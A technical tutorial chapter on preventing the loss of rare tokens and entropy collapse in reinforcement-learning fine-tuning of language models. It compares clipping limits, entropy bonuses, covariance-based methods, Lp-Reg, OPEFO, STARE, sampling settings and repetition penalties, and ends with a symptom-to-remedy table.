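If training loses a rare token that the target distribution would keep, the updates caused the loss. Changing how training computes the updates can help, even with the same reward and target. Changing how one samples from the trained model can also help, but only while the token still has some probability. Most of the update methods come from work on RLVR, which usually aims for longer runs with higher accuracy, so the evidence for them consists mostly of accuracy and entropy measurements.

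### The clipping limit

PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of outputs. For each token, the software tracks the ratio $w = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$ between its current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the batch. With advantage $A$, the token's contribution to the objective is

$$\min\big(wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

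where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Once a rewarded token's ratio passes $1+\varepsilon$, its gradient is zero for the rest of the batch. The same happens to a penalised token below $1-\varepsilon$.

At the usual limit of 0.2, a rewarded token that started with a probability of 0.01 gets no further push after reaching 0.012. The limit never restrains a token that starts above $1/1.2$, or about 0.83, because its probability would have to exceed 1 to reach the limit. A token at 0.9, for example, would have to reach 1.08.

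*DAPO* (2025), which introduced the algorithm of that name, found that the tokens hitting the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. It raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2, because a looser lower limit would let training push rare tokens towards zero. Under the new upper limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 in one batch. These increases compound, so a token that reached the limit in every batch would need 16 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with 22 under the old limit.

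When *DAPO* trained Qwen2.5-32B, the change clearly raised entropy but had little effect on accuracy. Adding it raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%, a gain of less than one problem on a 30-problem benchmark. Most of the overall rise from 30% to 50% came from other changes.

Later experiments support the claimed effect on entropy. Hao and colleagues found that loosening the upper limit slowed or reversed the fall in entropy, while loosening the lower limit made it worse. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that both limits affected entropy with random as well as real rewards, based on averages of three runs per setting.

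All of this depends on making several updates per batch, and *DAPO* made 16. Strictly on-policy training makes only one, so the ratio is exactly 1 when the gradient is computed and the limit has no effect. Xu and colleagues therefore call the higher limit incompatible with strict on-policy training, and Luo and colleagues describe it as largely inactive there.

Raising the upper limit uniformly also lets common tokens gain more probability. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, make the limit depend on the token's current probability $p$. With an upper limit of $0.3 - 0.3p$, for example, a token at 0.01 could rise to about 0.013, while one at 0.9 would stop at 0.92. Making the lower limit depend on $p$ as well reduces entropy, so they switch between the two during a run, for instance raising entropy in the first half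 and lowering it in the second.

### Entropy bonuses

The oldest remedy adds the policy's entropy to the objective. At each position, this bonus raises the logit of every token with a probability below $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy at that position, whether or not the token makes sense there. If "bergamot" and a stray bracket are equally unlikely at a position in a tea description, the bonus raises both logits by the same amount.

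Even a small chance of sampling a nonsense token at each position adds up over a long output. If nonsense tokens have a combined probability of 0.01% at each position, a 1,000-token answer has a 90% chance of containing none. At 0.1%, the chance is 37%.

In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) added a bonus with a weight of 0.002 to on-policy GRPO. With the bonus, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 23.3% rather than 48.6% for Qwen2.5-32B, and 50.4% rather than 57.4% for Qwen3-14B. These are each run's best scores, whether reached before or after training went wrong.

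Xu and colleagues used a weight five times as large on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with several updates per batch. Their best checkpoint beat plain GRPO, 47.8% to 45.5%, but after about 400 steps entropy grew uncontrollably and outputs became much longer. A weight that works for one model may not work for another. The comparison in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* includes an adaptive version that adjusts the weight to keep entropy above a chosen minimum. This changes the size of the bonus, but the bonus still doesn't distinguish good rare tokens from bad ones.

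Some methods instead give larger advantages to tokens at high-entropy positions. Hao and colleagues found that larger advantages amplify the change in entropy, whether it is rising or falling. Two such methods sped up the collapse of Qwen2.5-Math-7B once its entropy had started to fall.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues, whose work made the covariance formula prominent, proposed two methods that act on the tokens contributing most to it. Each token gets a score

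$$c_i = \big(\ln \pi(y_i) - \overline{\ln \pi}\big)\big(A_i - \bar A\big)$$

where the bars are averages over the batch. Clip-Cov chooses a few tokens at random from those with scores in a set range and discards their gradients. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest scores and adds a KL penalty that holds them near the policy that wrote the batch. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), which uses both as baselines, gives this penalty a weight of 1.

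*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training runs, used Clip-Cov on 0.02% of tokens, with scores between 1 and 5. If the average log-probability is −0.3 and the average advantage is zero, these settings mainly cancel penalties on moderately rare tokens. A common token in a rewarded output can score no more than $0.3A$, where $A$ is the advantage, because its log-probability is at most 0. It therefore reaches 1 only if the advantage exceeds 3.3. But a token with a probability of 0.05 in a failed output with an advantage of −1 scores 2.7. A token with a probability of 0.001 in the same output would score 6.6, which is above the range, so Clip-Cov would not protect it. KL-Cov has no upper cutoff and could select it.

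According to verl's guide to the two methods, they outperform GRPO by an average of 2.0% at 7 billion parameters and 6.4% at 32 billion. The larger model gained about 15% on AIME 2024 and 2025. In *What Broke & Why*, entropy fell slowly with Clip-Cov, from about 0.73 to 0.64, after earlier attempts to control it had failed.

Yu and colleagues got less consistent results. Of their six algorithms, Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy at 3 billion parameters (27.75%) and KL-Cov had the best at 7 billion (35.72%). But in the 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov run, accuracy on a standard set of maths problems dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. Outputs ran to the token limit, and the share that put an answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

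Clip-Cov couldn't rescue the run because its token scores depend on the advantages. If every answer fails in most groups, most advantages are zero, so hardly any token scores high enough to trigger the method.

### Protecting only the plausible rare tokens

Huang and colleagues argue for protecting words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which can start a new line of reasoning, rather than entropy itself. They call these words reasoning sparks. Under GRPO, the model increasingly used them only where it already gave them a high probability. With an entropy bonus, they appeared in many more places, but so did irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine".

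Their method, Lp-Reg, builds a filtered copy of the next-token distribution. It removes every token with less than 2% of the top token's probability and rescales the rest. It then adds a forward KL penalty, from the filtered copy to the policy, wherever the sampled token meets three conditions:

- its probability is among the lowest 0.5% or 1% in the batch;
- it survived the filter;
- its output scored below average.

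If the top token has a probability of 0.6, the cutoff is 0.012, so "However" at 0.03 qualifies for protection and "cost" at 0.002 does not.

The table gives average accuracy on the five maths benchmarks, in per cent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B, 8 updates per batch | Qwen2.5-32B, 1 update | Qwen3-14B, 8 updates | Qwen3-14B, 1 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.3 | 48.6 | 51.1 | 57.4 |
| Higher upper limit | 51.5 | – | 56.2 | – |
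| KL-Cov | 50.0 | – | 57.3 | – |
| Updating only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy | 51.5 | 50.7 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| Lp-Reg | 50.6 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 60.2 |

Lp-Reg scored highest only with one update per batch. For Qwen3-14B, switching GRPO to one update gained 6.3 points, as much as the best protective method gained with eight updates. Huang and colleagues also used each run's best score on the test benchmarks, which inflates every method's score and makes small differences hard to trust. Their evidence of stability is stronger. The 32-billion-parameter model trained with Lp-Reg for 3,000 steps without collapsing, and in their 14-billion-parameter runs the exploratory words stayed more frequent than under GRPO.

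It's less clear why the method works. Suppose "however" has a probability of 0.03 and the filter removes tokens with a combined probability of 0.02. In on-policy training with a step size of 1 and an advantage of −1, the ordinary update lowers the word's logit by 0.97. The KL term, at the paper's weight of 1, raises it by $0.03/0.98 - 0.03$, or about 0.0006. At a single position, the formula as printed therefore offers very little protection, and the benefit may come from how updates generalise or from implementation details.

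Removing the noise filter, so that even the rarest tokens were shielded, made entropy explode and accuracy collapse. The filter relies on the fact that, among tokens with probabilities below 0.1, exploratory words had a higher average probability than irrelevant ones throughout training. However, these averages came from hand-picked groups of words, and a filter based on a difference in averages can still misclassify many individual tokens.

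A word that is rare overall can still be likely in some contexts. "Bergamot" might have a probability of 0.2 after "black tea scented with", where Lp-Reg's filter would keep it, but only 0.001 in the opening sentence of a description, where the filter would treat it as noise. Lp-Reg therefore can't protect surprising uses of a word, which may be a loss in creative writing.

### Balancing the updates

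Xu and colleagues adjust all the tokens in a batch. Their method, OPEFO, estimates how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy. If the increases add up to $E_+$ and the decreases to $E_-$, it calculates

$$\lambda = \frac{E_- - E_+}{E_- + E_+}$$

and multiplies entropy-raising updates by $1+\lambda$ and entropy-lowering ones by $1-\lambda$. If the increases total 4 and the decreases total 6, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and both sides become 4.8. The method works with a single update per batch and never reverses the direction of a token's update.

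Their comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B covers most of the methods described so far. The second column gives the average score on six maths benchmarks, and the third gives the percentage of AIME 2024 problems solved in 32 attempts.

| Method | Average accuracy | AIME 2024, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 8 updates per batch | 45.5 | 59.8 |
| GRPO, 1 update per batch | 50.1 | 61.3 |
| Entropy bonus | 47.8 | 50.1 |
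| Higher upper limit | 49.8 | 57.7 |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7 | 59.0 |
| KL-Cov | 50.5 | 60.1 |
| OPEFO | 52.4 | 62.4 |

OPEFO has the best scores, but its lead over on-policy GRPO at pass@32 is only about a third of one problem. The higher clipping limit and the entropy bonus both raised entropy but solved fewer problems in 32 attempts than plain GRPO, so raising entropy evidently doesn't always add solutions.

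The paper's supporting tables also have problems. The table comparing OPEFO's variants labels its baseline as on-policy GRPO but lists the eight-update version's score of 45.5%. The correct baseline is 50.1%. Compared with that, a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.001 (its average during training) brings no gain, at 49.8%, and adjusting only one side adds at most 0.7 points. The paper also reports a lower pass@16 than pass@8 for the entropy bonus, which can't happen if both come from the same samples.

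Luo and colleagues' method, STARE, selects tokens by surprisal, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. In above-average outputs, it multiplies the advantages of the most surprising tokens by a factor greater than 1. A second version also shrinks the penalties on the most surprising tokens in below-average outputs. Both versions switch off when the batch's entropy reaches a target, which should keep entropy from growing out of control, as it can with entropy bonuses.

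STARE kept entropy near its target for more than 5,000 steps in 7-billion-parameter models and more than 1,500 steps in 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. Luo and colleagues report average accuracy 4–8% above DAPO and other baselines on AIME 2024 and 2025. Unlike Lp-Reg, STARE does not filter out noise. Appearing in a correct answer is some evidence that a token is useful, but every token shares the output's advantage, so a stray symbol in a correct answer gets the same boost as a clever step.

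Hao and colleagues' STEER gives less weight to any token whose update would change entropy greatly. They report that it outperformed other methods on six maths and three coding benchmarks.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *HEALing Entropy Collapse* that entropy fell much further with 32 training examples than with 1,000. Adding 1,000 general commonsense questions noticeably reduced the collapse, so a team with few prompts can try more varied data before changing the algorithm.

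### The case for damping rare tokens

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) recommend nearly the opposite in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*. They prove that, under mild assumptions about the network, the size of the gradient from one sampled token is roughly proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. A token with probability 0.01 therefore produces a gradient about ten times as large as one with probability 0.9.

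Each time a rare token is sampled, it produces a large update, but this happens so infrequently that the average update is small. The earlier result that rare tokens get small updates is about this average. When a batch contains hundreds of thousands of tokens, the large gradients from the rare ones can interfere with what the model is learning about the rest.

Yang and colleagues measured this interference in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to solve logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. When they updated the model using only tokens with probabilities below 0.25, the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 changed more than when they updated on the tokens above 0.75 directly. In ordinary training, slightly fewer than half of the rewarded tokens above 0.75 became more probable.

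One of their remedies multiplies each token's advantage by $\alpha p + 1 - \alpha$, where $p$ is the token's probability. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a token with probability 0.01 keeps about half its advantage, and one with probability 0.9 keeps 95%. The other remedy, Lopti, first updates the tokens with probabilities up to 0.5 and then the more probable ones, so that the second update can correct damage from the first. For a 3-billion-parameter model on the puzzles, they report improvements over GRPO of 35.9% with the first remedy, 38.5% with Lopti, and 46.2% with both.

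These gains are large, but they are in puzzle accuracy. Damping could either preserve or shrink the tail, because it weakens both penalties and rewards on rare tokens. STARE's second version also weakens the penalties, so the two methods differ mainly on rare tokens in *good* outputs, which STARE boosts and Yang and colleagues damp. Damping these tokens may do no harm on a puzzle with one right answer, but for the tea merchant it would weaken the already weak push that keeps "bergamot" in use. A reasonable compromise is to reduce penalties on plausible rare tokens first, and to boost rewarded ones only if the tail still shrinks.

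### What sampling can repair

Sampling settings can raise the probability of tokens that have become less likely, provided they are still more likely than unsuitable ones. Suppose the merchant's trained model gives "delightful" a probability of 0.9 at some position, "lovely" 0.099 and "bergamot" 0.001, with a negligible remainder spread over 50,000 unsuitable tokens. Discarding every token below 0.0001 and then sampling at a temperature of 1.5 raises "bergamot" to about 0.009. The discarding has to come first, because a high temperature would otherwise make the unsuitable tokens more likely too.

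Now suppose "bergamot" has fallen to one in a billion, the same probability as each of the unsuitable tokens. At a temperature of 2, it appears about once in 90,000 draws, while unsuitable tokens make up 56% of the output. A cutoff that removes those tokens also removes "bergamot", because their probabilities are the same. No setting that uses only the probabilities at this position can therefore restore the word. Drawing more samples without raising the temperature is also unlikely to recover it, since 10,000 draws have only a 0.001% chance of including it.

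A different prompt might still work, because a word can be nearly impossible in one context and common in another. Verbalized sampling uses this to recover answers that a model rarely gives when asked for a single answer. If the model answers "bergamot" when asked directly which citrus oil is in Earl Grey, it still has the knowledge and has only become less likely to use it.

A higher temperature can help more during training, because rare tokens that are sampled can then be rewarded and become more probable. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) proves that when a policy is collapsing, raising the temperature adds a component to the update that increases entropy relative to training at a lower temperature. Even at a higher temperature, a token whose probability has fallen to one in a billion will almost never be sampled, so the temperature is best raised before tokens become that rare.

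Repetition penalties are used to stop loops. The standard repetition penalty lowers the logit of any token already used, by the same amount whether it has appeared once or a hundred times. A frequency penalty grows with each use. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that neither suits long reasoning traces. A frequency penalty of 0.3 lowers the logit of a full stop that has appeared 50 times by 15, which divides its odds by about 3 million. In one of their examples, the reasoning model QwQ-32B repeated a token until the penalty ruled it out, then started repeating another.

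The LZ penalty, an alternative to the standard repetition penalties, simulates a file compressor over a window of recent text. A token that continues a copy of an earlier passage adds almost nothing to the compressed size, while a new one adds many bits. The method multiplies this added size by a chosen strength and adds the result to the token's logit. This makes the model less likely to continue a copied passage but mostly leaves ordinary reuse of single words unaffected. In the reported experiments, open reasoning models with the LZ penalty could use greedy decoding with no degenerate repetition and no loss of ability, while repetition rates under the standard penalties sometimes reached 4% or more. The method needs a little extra computation and may interfere when the user wants repetition.

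Like the compression test for ZAYA1-8B, the LZ penalty is applied to one output at a time, so it can't stop a model from writing the same description for every customer. It also can't make the right missing word more likely than other words, because blocking a loop only shifts probability to whatever the model ranks next.

### Matching the symptom to a remedy

When a useful output has almost vanished, the most reliable repair is to return to an earlier checkpoint or train again on stored examples that contain it. For less severe losses, the table lists a first fix to try. Several causes can produce the same symptom, so it's best to make one change at a time and repeat the measurement that revealed the problem.

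| Symptom | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy falls fast, with several updates per batch | The clipping limit restrains rare rewarded tokens | Try one update per batch, or raise only the upper limit to about 0.28 |
| Entropy falls fast, with one update per batch | Updates on common rewarded tokens outweigh the rest | Reweight tokens, as in OPEFO or STARE |
| Entropy falls fast on a small training set | The policy overfits a few prompts | Mix in general prompts |
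| Entropy and length surge while accuracy drops | An entropy bonus is promoting noise | Remove the bonus, or use a method that stops at a target entropy |
| Entropy holds steady but the frequency-rank tail shrinks | Penalties fall on rare tokens in low-scoring outputs | Reduce penalties on plausible rare tokens |
| Rare tokens also lose their weight in the calculated target | The reward or a small β favours other outputs | Change the reward or β |
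| Correct answers to the same prompt become near-copies | Training concentrates on one of several good outputs | Reward rare correct outputs, or use distribution matching |
| Variety is already low before reinforcement learning | Narrow supervised data | Use more varied examples |
| Loops appear only at low temperature | Decoding | Raise the temperature or use the LZ penalty |
| Loops appear at temperature 1, but not in the reference model | The reward pays for repetition | Give looping outputs no reward |
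| Wrong answers keep getting longer | The loss divides by output length | Divide by a constant |
| Outputs shrink to the shortest that pass the check | Longer outputs have more chances to fail | Match the reference model's distribution over passing outputs |
| Nearly every answer fails and runs to the token limit | Too few groups have any difference in reward | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
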